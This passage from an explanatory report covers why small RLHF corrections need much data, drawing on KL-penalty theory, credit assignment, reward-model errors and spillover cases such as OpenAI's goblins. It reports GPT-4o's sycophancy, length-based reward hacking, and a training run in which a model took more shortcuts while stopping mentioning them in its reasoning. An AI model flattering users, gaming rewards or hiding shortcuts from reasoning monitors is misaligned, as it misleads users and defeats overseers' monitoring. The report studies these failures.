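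The penalty helps because it makes the best policy change gradually as the scores change. A tiny error in the scores then shifts the probabilities only slightly, and the resulting loss is proportional to the square of the error. Without the penalty, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring answer, so a tiny error can make it switch to a different one.

The faster rate applies only over a limited range. For a related problem, Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the number of samples needed grows as 1/s² until the shortfall falls below β, the strength of the penalty, and as 1/s after that. In Liu's setting, the rewards are known and the samples are steps in a simulated environment, so the figures don't translate directly into human comparisons.

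The faster rate does not remove the 1/d² rule for a small correction. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often, and their reward gap d is much smaller than β. Ignoring the gap leaves a shortfall of only about d²/(8β), because the penalty would have allowed only a slight change anyway. To make the correction, the developer must get the shortfall s below that amount. The number of comparisons needed is proportional to 1/(βs), so it is again a multiple of 1/d².

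The constants can also be enormous. For rewards between 0 and 1, the online guarantee of Wu and colleagues contains a factor of e^(1/β). With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, that factor would be e^50, or about 5 × 10²¹. This is only a rough comparison, because InstructGPT's rewards were not confined to that range, but a guarantee this large can't be used to estimate how many labels a real run needs.

### What a pre-trained model already knows

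The theorems have to hold for the hardest case that fits their assumptions. A pre-trained language model is probably a much easier case.

The last layer of a large language model typically outputs a few thousand numbers, which Zhu and colleagues suggest using as the features. With 4,000 features, getting the typical error down to 0.1 would take about 400,000 comparisons even if all the constants were 1. Yet Ziegler and colleagues changed the style of a model's stories with 5,000 judgements. The bound allows for the possibility that all 4,000 features matter equally and that the reward model starts with no information about any of them. If one feature already corresponds to "ends with an unneeded offer", the number of comparisons needed would be closer to 100 than to 400,000.

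Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that meaningful prompts and answers usually occupy only a small part of the space of possible features. They also keep the features fixed to make the mathematics manageable, whereas real reward models adjust them during training. Adjusting them could help if it produces a feature for closing offers, or hurt if it produces one for something that merely accompanies them, and the theorems don't establish which happens.

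The vote counts in the table also don't measure how far a model generalizes from each comparison. A model that understands what an offer of help is may apply what it learned from an egg recipe to a question about tax. The counts are calculated as if it does, since they pool all the pairs as evidence about one preference. If the model treated recipes and tax as separate cases, it would need enough comparisons for each.

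However, pre-training cannot add information to a labeler's choice. If labelers are nearly indifferent between two responses or don't notice the difference, their choices are close to random, no matter which model is trained on them. A good model can only start with a better estimate of what labelers want.

The developer, however, can widen the gap. Suppose the labeling guidelines say to reject any unneeded offer, and labelers follow that rule 95% of the time when the answers are otherwise equal. The gap rises from 0.2 to about 2.9, and fewer than ten such comparisons are enough to establish the direction. The reward model would still have to learn that the offer was the reason for the rejections.

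## Why is one score for a whole answer a weak training signal?

A reward model gives one score for a complete answer. If an assistant uses 500 tokens to explain how to boil an egg and then adds an unrequested offer of recipes, the score is slightly lower, but it doesn't show which sentence lowered it. Training has to separate the effect of the offer from that of the rest of the reply by averaging over many rollouts, which takes a lot of computation but no extra human labels.

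### One score, 500 tokens

A language model builds an answer token by token, so the logarithm of the answer's probability is a sum over its tokens. Putting that sum into the policy gradient gives

change in parameters ∝ Ψ · Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is token number t. There is only one Ψ, and it multiplies the gradient of every token. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes this as simple and scalable, but adds that it remains hard to know which tokens were responsible for success or failure. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

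Suppose the offer takes up the last 15 of the 500 tokens and pulls the score below average. Because all 500 tokens get the same Ψ, the update makes the offer less probable, along with the correct cooking time, the advice about cold water and every comma.

These errors shrink over many rollouts. When other replies give the same cooking time without the offer and score above average, training makes the cooking time more likely again. The cooking time appears about equally often in high-scoring and low-scoring replies, so the increases and decreases in its probability nearly cancel. The offer lowers the score whenever it appears, so training keeps making it less likely.

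### How much averaging it takes

A simple model shows how many rollouts this needs. Suppose the offer appears in a share q of rollouts and lowers the score by d, while everything else about the replies makes the score vary with a standard deviation of σ. An average rollout then pushes the offer down by an amount proportional to d · q(1 − q), but the push varies at random by about σ · √(q(1 − q)). Averaging over N rollouts divides the random part by √N, so the useful push exceeds the noise only when

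N > σ² / (d² · q(1 − q))

With a gap of 0.2, a standard deviation of 1 and offers in 20% of replies, N has to be above about 160. Once training has cut the offers to 1% of replies, N has to be above about 2,500. The last few offers are the hardest to remove because the policy rarely produces one for the reward model to give a lower score.

This counts only the noise in the push on the offer's 15 tokens. The other 485 tokens also get random pushes. Pushes on different tokens are roughly uncorrelated, so their variances add up, and the whole reply produces about 33 times the variance of those 15 tokens alone. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, also attributes the high variance of the basic policy gradient to giving every token the same signal. *Think, then Score* (2026) cites experiments in which the variance grew with response length.

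A more accurate reward model does not necessarily help. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training can be extremely slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model if the policy's answers all get similar scores. A less accurate reward model that spreads the scores further apart can train the policy faster. This is a problem for small corrections because a reward model that has correctly learned a slight dislike of closing offers will give answers with and without them similar scores.

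### One bit per episode

An episode is one complete attempt at a task, here one rollout and its score. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) argues that an episode of policy-gradient training can supply only about one bit of information, regardless of the episode's length or the model's size.

The gradients in the formula depend only on the policy and the text it produced, so Ψ is the only term that depends on what the developer wants. One episode therefore can't give the policy more information about that goal than Ψ contains, which is at most one bit if the score is either right or wrong.

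Supervised fine-tuning gets information from every token of an example answer. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that each token usually provides about one bit, so a 500-token example provides about 500 bits.

Toby Ord estimated in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that pre-training yields about 3 bits of information per token for most of training. A reasoning model may generate 10,000 tokens before receiving a signal of whether it solved a problem, and an agent on a long task may generate a million. Ord concluded that switching from pre-training to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

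The upper end of that range is too high for the egg question. At 3 bits per token, 500 tokens come to 1,500 bits, so the gap for an ordinary chat answer is in the hundreds or low thousands. A reward model's score can also convey more than one bit because it has more levels than right and wrong, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

A right-or-wrong score conveys a full bit only when both outcomes are equally likely. If the score recorded only whether the reply contained an offer, it would convey 0.72 bits while 20% of replies contained one and 0.08 bits once 1% did.

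*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a blog post, illustrates the gap with a toy task in which a tiny network had to memorise one number. The network learned the number in 2 episodes when it was trained on the number itself. When the only feedback was whether each guess was right, it took 19 episodes with 10 possible numbers, 129 with 100, and 599 with 500. An attempt to repeat the test with a language model failed (3 of 120 runs succeeded), so the toy result is only an illustration.

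### Testing the claim with very small adapters

If reinforcement learning supplies so little information, a model should need very little room to store what it learns. Thinking Machines Lab tested this with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small sets of extra parameters that a developer trains while leaving the original model frozen. The method replaces each weight matrix W with

W + γBA

where γ is a constant and B and A are two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 17 million numbers. At rank 1, the smallest setting, B is a single column and A a single row, so together they contain only 8,192.

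In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, training a rank-1 adapter worked as well as training the entire model. One run used about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each, which supplies at most 320,000 bits at one bit per rollout. The rank-1 adapter for that 8-billion-parameter model had 3 million parameters, easily enough to store that much information. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, low-rank adapters fell behind full training once the dataset exceeded their capacity.

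*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) shrank the adapter much further. Using reinforcement learning to train 13 parameters (26 bytes) of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model raised its score on grade-school math problems from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning with the same 13 parameters reached 83%. With 120 parameters, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised fine-tuning 84%.

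Neither experiment measures how many bits the model received. The run with 13 parameters used about 90,000 rollouts, so the model could have received at most 90,000 bits. Yet 208 bits were enough to store most of the improvement, so the change must have been small. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pre-training data may have included similar problems, in which case reinforcement learning mostly brought out an ability the model already had.

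### Why a few bits can be enough

Critics of the bit-counting argument point out that reinforcement learning often changes a pre-trained model noticeably within tens to thousands of updates. In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a standard algorithm raised a small model's score on a mathematics competition from 9.5% to 19.0% with 1,024 new rollouts and about 250 updates.

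The few bits in a score concern the goal, while most of the bits in supervised learning concern something else. A 500-token example answer about eggs contains about 500 bits, but nearly all of them describe how one writer explains eggs. Hardly any concern the missing offer, and supervised fine-tuning trains on all of them alike. Morris and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning separates the relevant information from the rest, because features that affect the score go up and down with it and other features don't. Over fresh rollouts, the effects of the relevant features accumulate and those of the others cancel out. Ord similarly concedes that much internet text, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, is of little value to learn.

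A small correction is a favourable case for this argument. The assistant in the example already ends 80% of its replies without an offer, so it only has to learn to do this more often, which probably takes few bits.

### When the score comes from a reward model

Most of the evidence for fast learning comes from mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. In RLHF, the score is an estimate learned from noisy human choices. Whether the few bits of information in each score still move the model toward the goal depends on what kind of errors the scores contain.

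Random errors mostly slow learning down. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) summarises a checker's reliability in one number,

J = 1 − (share of good answers marked bad) − (share of bad answers marked good)

According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, theory predicts that the policy learns at a speed proportional to J, drifts when J is zero and gets worse when J is negative. In one experiment it covers, researchers reversed the scores on 40% of questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct scores. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also reports that such noise mainly affects how fast the model learns.

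Models vary a lot in how much noise they tolerate. A Llama model collapsed when researchers reversed 30% of the scores, although J was still 0.4. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that, in most settings, results with up to 30% noise were close to those with clean scores. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% on mathematics and science, but their results on a set of graph problems were already worse at 50%.

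Systematic errors are worse than random ones, and *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that real-world noise is often systematic. A reward model's errors can be systematic too. If it has learned to give long answers low scores when what people disliked was the offers in them, it repeats the error on every rollout, so more rollouts only lead to more over-optimisation.

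The argument that a score's few bits are relevant ones applies only partly to RLHF. A rollout's score carries information about the reward model, and about what people want only to the extent that the reward model learned it from the comparisons. More rollouts cannot add information about people that the comparisons did not contain.

### Computing or labels

The weakness of a single score mainly increases the amount of computing that training needs. Going from 160 rollouts to 2,500 takes about 16 times as much computing but no additional labels.

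The number of rollouts may not be what limits a small correction. InstructGPT's training run used 256,000 rollouts, about 100 times the 2,500 needed under the simple model when offers appear in 1% of replies. A run of that size could detect even a slight penalty on a rare habit, provided the reward model has learned the penalty correctly. The developer needs people to teach the reward model that penalty, for the reasons in the previous section.

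The two costs meet when the policy drifts so far that the developer has to collect fresh comparisons, as Meta did for Llama 2.

### Dividing the score without new labels

For credit assignment, PPO trains a value model alongside the policy to predict the final score from the answer so far. If the prediction drops when the reply turns to recipes, PPO can direct the penalty at those tokens. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular newer algorithm, has no value model. It compares several rollouts for the same prompt and gives every token in a rollout the same credit.

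In practice, value models for language have been too inaccurate to rely on. When Manvi and colleagues used only an ordinary value model to assign credit in PPO, the policy scored 11.5% on the mathematics competition, compared with 17.3% when PPO relied mostly on the final result. They then gave the value model other rollouts for the same problem, along with their results. Its average error in the middle third of an answer fell from 0.29 to 0.12, and the policy's score rose to 29.3%.

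The gain is large, but the count of 1,024 new rollouts excludes most of the computation, because the value model had already trained on a large set of earlier rollouts, 32 for each problem. The experiment also used one small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, and answers that were either right or wrong.

Reward models can also be trained to give useful scores partway through an answer. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) found that most ordinary reward models, given only the first half of each answer, did little better than chance at picking the one people preferred. Nikulkov added two terms to the training formula that push the score at each token towards the final score and keep neighbouring scores close together. Accuracy on half-finished answers rose to as much as 88.9%, using the same comparisons. When an answer listing Fibonacci numbers gave 10 instead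 of 8, the score fell sharply at that token.

This cut reinforcement learning's peak memory by 27% and its time per step by 19%, but the resulting policy was only as good as before.

Dividing the score too finely can make training worse. In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that human preferences concern sentences or larger units, so a score for each token is partly guesswork that amplifies noise in the labels. They estimated each sentence's contribution by replacing it with alternatives and measuring how the reward model's score changed, then made limited adjustments to the score within sentences. An AI judge preferred the resulting model in 53% of comparisons and a model trained with standard RLHF in 36.5%. Versions that divided the score only among tokens were more likely to become unstable early in training.

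All of these methods redistribute the score that the reward model already gives. If that score wrongly penalizes length, they will assign the penalty more precisely to particular words, but they won't correct it.

### Asking people which part they disliked

A more direct remedy is to have labelers mark the passage they object to. The reward model is then trained with the reason for each choice, and the policy is trained with information about which tokens lowered the score.

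In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, using an automatic toxicity detector as the reward. One version got a single score at the end of each text. The other got a score after each sentence, equal to how much that sentence had changed the toxicity. The single score reduced toxicity from 0.192 to 0.130, while the sentence scores reduced it to 0.081 in fewer training steps. They also left the model's fluency almost unchanged, whereas the single score made it noticeably worse.

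Labelers then reviewed answers to factual questions. They marked irrelevant or repetitive passages and false or unverifiable sentences, and noted when an answer left something out. This took about 6 minutes and cost $1.65 per question, the same as having labelers compare four whole answers. The separate reward model for missing information matched human judgments on 70.9% of pairs, compared with 57.2% for the one trained on overall preferences.

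The policy trained on marked passages made fewer factual errors than the one trained on overall preferences, and labelers preferred its answers 30.5% to 24.5%, with the rest tied. But it showed little or no improvement over the starting model in avoiding irrelevant text, which would include an unrequested offer of recipes. Training on overall preferences made irrelevance worse.

A newer method uses labelers' marks to build better comparisons. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked labelers to highlight what they liked and disliked in two answers and explain why. The model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time. Each rewrite produced a pair of answers that differed by a single edit, which makes it much clearer why one is better.

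The marking added little time because labelers spent most of their time reading. They took 455 seconds for a pair of answers, compared with 419 when they only chose one. The marks yielded about ten training pairs, compared with one from an ordinary choice.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on these single-edit pairs earned an Elo rating of 1634 from human judges, against 1465 for one trained on ordinary comparisons. That gap corresponds to winning about 73% of the time. The test had only 40 prompts, and the result was barely statistically significant. The quality of the pairs also mattered more than their number. A model trained on only 277 of the 1,303 pairs scored 1620.

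For closing offers, this kind of feedback could save many labels, because a labeler who marks the offer in one reply gives the developer a pair of replies that differ only in the offer. The labeler still has to notice the offer and object to it. In a study by CH-Wang and colleagues, labelers showed negligible agreement on exactly which passages to mark. The researchers think this reflects varied tastes and labelers not marking everything they would object to. An offer that one labeler leaves unmarked is therefore weak evidence that the offer is welcome.

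Identifying the faulty passage also doesn't ensure that training will change only that passage. When Wu, Hu and colleagues gave the relevance score more weight, the share of passages that their reward model classified as relevant rose from 51% to 64%. But the answers also became about a quarter shorter, and the share of sentences rated factually correct fell from 82% to 76%.

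## Why does a small correction spill over into other behaviour?

A correction needs data to change the behaviour within its scope (the prompts where it should apply) and to keep all other behaviour the same. Preserving the other behaviour can take more data, because the developer wants to change one behaviour without affecting an open-ended set of others.

Training an assistant to make fewer unneeded offers of help can also reduce its useful ones. When a user writes that the landlord has changed the locks, for example, an offer to draft a letter is useful. Suppose the assistant makes an offer in 80% of the conversations that call for one and in 20% of those that don't. Training then cuts the unneeded offers from 20% to 1%, which divides their odds by about 25. If the same training divides the odds of a useful offer by 25, useful offers fall from 80% to 14%.

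To prevent this, the developer needs another set of comparisons, in which labelers prefer useful offers. Related behaviours, such as ending with a clarifying question or a safety warning, may need their own sets.

### How goblins got into ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a case of spillover from start to finish. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Both words were still uncommon enough that nobody was very worried.

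Goblin mentions jumped again with GPT-5.4, and this time staff found a pattern. ChatGPT let users pick a personality, which added hidden instructions to the conversation. The "Nerdy" instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy conversations produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. That is nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in other conversations.

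Playful instructions could account for some of this, but OpenAI suspected its training as well, because mentions seemed to increase from one model release to the next. With the help of Codex, its coding agent, the company compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. One reward stood out, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style. It tended to score the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI had been rewarding goblins without knowing it. (The company does not say whether this reward came from human comparisons or from an AI judge.)

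The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as creature words became more common with those instructions, they also became more common without them, by nearly the same proportion. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with other creatures, in the examples it had prepared for GPT-5.5. This reuse creates a loop in which a model's mentions of goblins become training examples that make later mentions more common.

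OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.4 mentioned creatures less once the personality was gone. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. For Codex, OpenAI added a written instruction to limit these mentions.

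The evidence that the Nerdy reward was the source of the goblins is good but circumstantial. OpenAI compared answers and tracked rates over training, but it does not report retraining a model without the reward to see whether the goblins disappeared.

### When the reward favours the wrong feature

A reward model learns whatever predicts people's choices, even if it isn't why they made them. Length is the best-known example. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and Xu (2023) studied three settings and found that most of the rise in reward during RLHF came from longer answers. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over supervised fine-tuning. They traced the problem mainly to the reward models, which had picked up length biases from the comparisons. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) plotted the scores of 4,000 answers from a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and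 harmlessness data, and also found a strong link between length and score.

Training against closing offers could instead bias the reward model toward shorter answers. Suppose two answers are identical except that one ends with a 15-token offer, and people's dislike of the offer amounts to a reward gap of 0.2. A reward model can fit their choices by subtracting 0.2 for an offer or about 0.013 for every token. Both rules give the same gap on pairs like this one. But under the second rule, deleting 150 tokens of useful explanation would raise the policy's reward by 2, ten times as much as deleting the offer.

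Matched pairs remove most of the confusion between the offer and the rest of the answer, but a reward model can still treat length as a sign of the offer. The developer also needs pairs in which the longer answer has no offer and is better. A general collection of comparisons will contain some of these, so a reward model trained on both that collection and the matched pairs is less likely to make this mistake.

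Researchers have developed corrections for length bias. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a term to the reward model's training that discourages it from relying on spurious features. The stronger this term was, the higher the reward model ranked shorter answers among 50 samples for each prompt. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses a small extra model to learn how reward varies with length, whereas earlier methods had assumed a linear relationship or ignored its shape. These methods help with a bias that someone already knows about, but nobody at OpenAI would have thought to correct for a bias toward goblins.

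People's choices can also reward agreement by accident, because people often like answers that agree with them. A reward learned from their reactions can then push a model towards flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI released what it expected to be a fairly subtle update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

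The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and because the changes were made together, it is hard to tell how much the ratings contributed.

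OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the new model, but no evaluation before launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the evaluation and trial results. It finished the release on a Friday, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the old version on Monday. Its first note on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, acknowledged that even desirable qualities, such as trying to be supportive, can have unintended side effects.

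A penalty can miss its target in the same way as a reward. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating, such as a program that passes its tests without solving the problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty meant for shortcuts also affected the written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

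The developers wanted the model to take fewer shortcuts, but the training run led it to discuss shortcuts less. Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty was calculated without the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

The same mistake may not always do this much harm. OpenAI found that some of its automated graders could see models' reasoning during training, and it presented evidence that the reasoning was still useful for monitoring. Redwood Research mostly agreed with this analysis in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

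### Every answer comes from the same parameters

Even a perfect reward on the training prompts would leave a problem, because the same parameters produce the model's answers to all other prompts. Suppose one small training step uses answer y to prompt x. The logarithm of the probability of some other answer, y′ to prompt x′, then changes by approximately

η · Ψ · ( ∇ log π(y | x) · ∇ log π(y′ | x′) )

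Here η is the step size and Ψ, as before, measures how good the first answer was. Each gradient is a list with one number for every parameter. The dot between them multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The total is large and positive if the same adjustments would make both answers more probable, and the step then moves both probabilities in the same direction. If the total is zero, the step doesn't change the second answer's probability.

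A closing offer about eggs and a closing offer about tax probably depend on many of the same parameters. Comparisons about recipes therefore also correct the answers about tax, which saves the developer a great deal of money. But the offer to write to the landlord, which is outside the scope of the correction, probably depends on those parameters too. A developer can't get generalisation within the scope of a correction without some risk of spillover beyond it.

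OpenAI's measurements are consistent with this explanation. If training raises a rare word's log-odds (the logarithm of its odds) by the same amount in every context, the word becomes more frequent by about the same factor everywhere. The absolute increase is much smaller where the word was rarer, so it is easy to overlook there.

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, found a similar regularity in sycophancy. They gave open models multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor, a friend or a dog favoured a particular answer. On average, the hint raised that answer's log-odds by a roughly constant amount, even when the prompt warned the model not to trust the source. In separate synthetic experiments, they showed how reward training with a KL penalty changes a model's answers both with and without a hint. Training a model to respond differently to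 hints can therefore also change its answers when there is no hint.

### A stronger KL penalty also resists the correction

The KL penalty applies to any movement of the policy away from the starting model, including the intended correction. Raising the penalty's strength, β, to prevent side effects therefore also penalizes the correction more heavily.

In the formula behind DPO, the best possible policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), up to normalisation, where r is the answer's reward and β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose the reward model correctly scores answers with unneeded offers 0.2 lower, but also accidentally scores answers with some unrelated habit 0.1 higher, and that this habit appears in 1% of answers. If offers and the habit occur independently in the starting model's answers, the best policy multiplies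 the odds of an offer by e^(−0.2/β) and the odds of the habit by e^(0.1/β). Lowering β therefore makes unneeded offers rarer but also makes the habit more common.

| β | Unneeded offers (20% at the start) | Unrelated habit (1% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.4% | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| 0.06 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 0.02 | 0.001% | 60% |

With a strong penalty, the habit hardly spreads but many of the offers remain, while a penalty weak enough to remove nearly all the offers lets the habit become five times as common. The last row uses InstructGPT's setting, though a real run would normally stop long before reaching the best possible policy.

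No choice of β fixes the mistake in the reward model, and fixing it with human comparisons could take more labels than the correction itself. By the 1/d² rule, detecting that people dislike the offer takes about 790 comparisons between answers that differ in the offer, while ruling out a preference of 0.1 for the habit takes about 3,100 between answers that differ in the habit. Only 2% of random pairs would differ in a habit this rare, so the developer would need to label more than 150,000 random pairs. A developer who already suspects the habit can check for it with much less work by comparing the reward model's scores for answers with and without it, as OpenAI did for goblins.

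The KL penalty also does little to stop rare habits from becoming more common. Cutting offers from 20% of answers to 1% produces a KL divergence of about 0.18. If "goblin" appears in one answer in 1,000 and becomes 175% more common, that adds only about 0.001 to the divergence. At a β of 0.02, the penalty for this increase would be 0.00002 points of reward, so even a tiny accidental preference for goblins in the reward would outweigh it.

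Training measures the divergence only on the prompts it uses. If none of them calls for a useful offer, the policy can stop making useful offers without being penalised. To address this, C3PO, a method discussed in a later section, adds prompts from outside the scope of the correction and trains the model to keep its old answers to them.

### Checking everything else

A developer can't protect a behaviour until someone notices that it has changed. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy in April 2025, and it counted mentions of goblins in its models' output that November only because a researcher had happened to see some.

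*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated search for side effects. The method gives the original and the changed model the same prompts, grouped by topic. A language model compares about 20 pairs of answers from a group and describes a possible difference in plain English. Another model then scores how well each new answer fits that description, without being told which model wrote it. The method keeps a proposed difference only if these scores distinguish the two models better than chance, after correcting for the number of differences tested.

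To test the method, the researchers secretly instructed one copy of a model to adopt a persona. Across 36 personas, tried four times each, the method identified the persona every time, even from prompts about other subjects. The researchers also examined real changes to models, including knowledge editing, which alters particular facts a model has learned. In that test, on prompts covering 135 kinds of behaviour, the method confirmed differences in about 41. Many were slight, but 41 is a lot for a narrow change. Knowledge editing is not RLHF, so the result is weak evidence of how often a small correction made with comparisons would spill over.

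The study's three prompt collections contain nearly 160,000 prompts in total. Generating and comparing the answers takes computing time, but the method finds differences without human labels. People still have to decide which differences matter, and fixing any of them may require new comparisons.

### Accidental changes can be cheap

Small corrections take a lot of data, but RLHF can make some other small changes without it. OpenAI's training produced a fondness for goblins, which is a very small change, without any comparisons about goblins being collected. A slight bias in the reward was enough once training had applied it to many rollouts.

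Any reward accidentally reinforces many features of a model's replies, and people notice the few that grow into habits. This makes accidental changes look somewhat easier to produce than deliberate ones. A developer who wants fewer closing offers of help has to change that one feature in the right direction, stop at the right point, and leave the useful offers alone. Most of the data is needed to meet these requirements.

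The goblin case also suggests that some habits can be corrected with less human feedback. OpenAI removed a reward and filtered data to fix the problem, and its account mentions no new human comparisons. If the closing offers came from a similar fault in the reward, a developer could fix that fault instead of collecting thousands of choices against them. But the developer would have to find it in time. OpenAI first noticed the goblins in November, and by the time it had traced them to the Nerdy reward, the next model was already in training.

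## Does the cost grow with the size of the model?

A larger model costs more to train, but it does not seem to need more human comparisons. The cost of RLHF includes the comparisons people supply, the reward model trained on them, the computing for each update, and the price of a competent judgement. Only the computing rises directly with the number of parameters.

### The labels train the reward model

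In the standard pipeline, the comparisons train only the reward model, so the policy's size has no direct effect on how many comparisons a developer needs. Ouyang and colleagues used the same comparisons and the same 6-billion-parameter reward model to train InstructGPT policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, so the largest policy needed no more comparisons than the smallest.

Size could still matter indirectly. A larger policy may write answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, or answers so good that labelers can barely choose between them. DPO also has no separate reward model, so the policy itself learns from the comparisons. This raises the question of whether a larger network needs more comparisons to learn the same preference.

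Theory gives little reason to think that larger models need more data. The 1/d² rule describes people's votes and does not involve a model. The bound of Zhu and colleagues does grow with the number of features in the model's last layer. Llama 3 has 4,096 such features at 8 billion parameters and 8,192 at 70 billion. Even under this worst-case bound, a model with nearly nine times as many parameters would need only twice as many comparisons.

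### A threshold near 2,000 comparisons

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI. The study replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. The researchers used it to score 100,000 pairs of answers and always labelled the higher-scoring answer as the better one. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy against each small model and used the gold scores to check whether the answers had really improved.

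Let D be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The gain in gold score followed two simple curves:

best of n samples: gain = D · (a − b · D)

reinforcement learning: gain = D · (a − b · log D)

The constant a describes how quickly quality improves at first, and b describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. For best-of-n sampling, the gain reaches its peak of a²/(4b) at D = a/(2b), so halving b doubles both the peak gain and the distance the policy can move before the gain starts to shrink. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using experiments with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

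Under reinforcement learning, *a* was nearly the same for reward models of every size, while *b* fell smoothly as size increased. With the same number of labels, a larger reward model therefore let the policy improve for longer before over-optimisation set in.

With fewer than about 2,000 labelled comparisons, reward models of all sizes did little better than chance. Above that threshold, they all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Larger models did not need many fewer comparisons to cross the threshold, but the researchers noted that this contradicted other results inside OpenAI and could be an artefact of their set-up.

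The threshold is a poor estimate of how much data a small correction needs, because these comparisons covered overall quality across a wide range of instructions and the largest reward model trained on them had only 3 billion parameters. But the experiment did show that the reward models lacked information. Training on four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, while training on the same comparisons four times didn't change it.

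A developer may also be able to replace some of the labels with a larger reward model. The researchers suspected that two reward models with the same loss on unseen comparisons would hold up equally well under optimisation, whether they had reached that loss through more data or more parameters, and they found weak evidence for this.

### Larger reward models get more from the same labels

Newer studies also suggest that larger reward models learn more from each comparison. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges, which are language models that pick the better of two answers, on the same set of about 21,800 pairs of stories. The judges ranged from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A 32-billion-parameter gold model labeled the pairs and rated the results.

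They used these judges to train a 4-billion-parameter policy. Going from a 4-billion to a 14-billion-parameter judge raised the policy's best Elo rating from 1488 to 1719, which means the policy trained with the larger judge would beat the other about 79% of the time. So it helped to use a judge larger than the policy. The pattern was less regular for judges that wrote out their reasoning first, where the 8-billion-parameter judge slightly outperformed the 14-billion one.

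These ratings may be a poor guide to human taste. In the run with the 4-billion-parameter judge, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version of the policy opened with the same line. A person reading several of them would probably have objected to the repetition.

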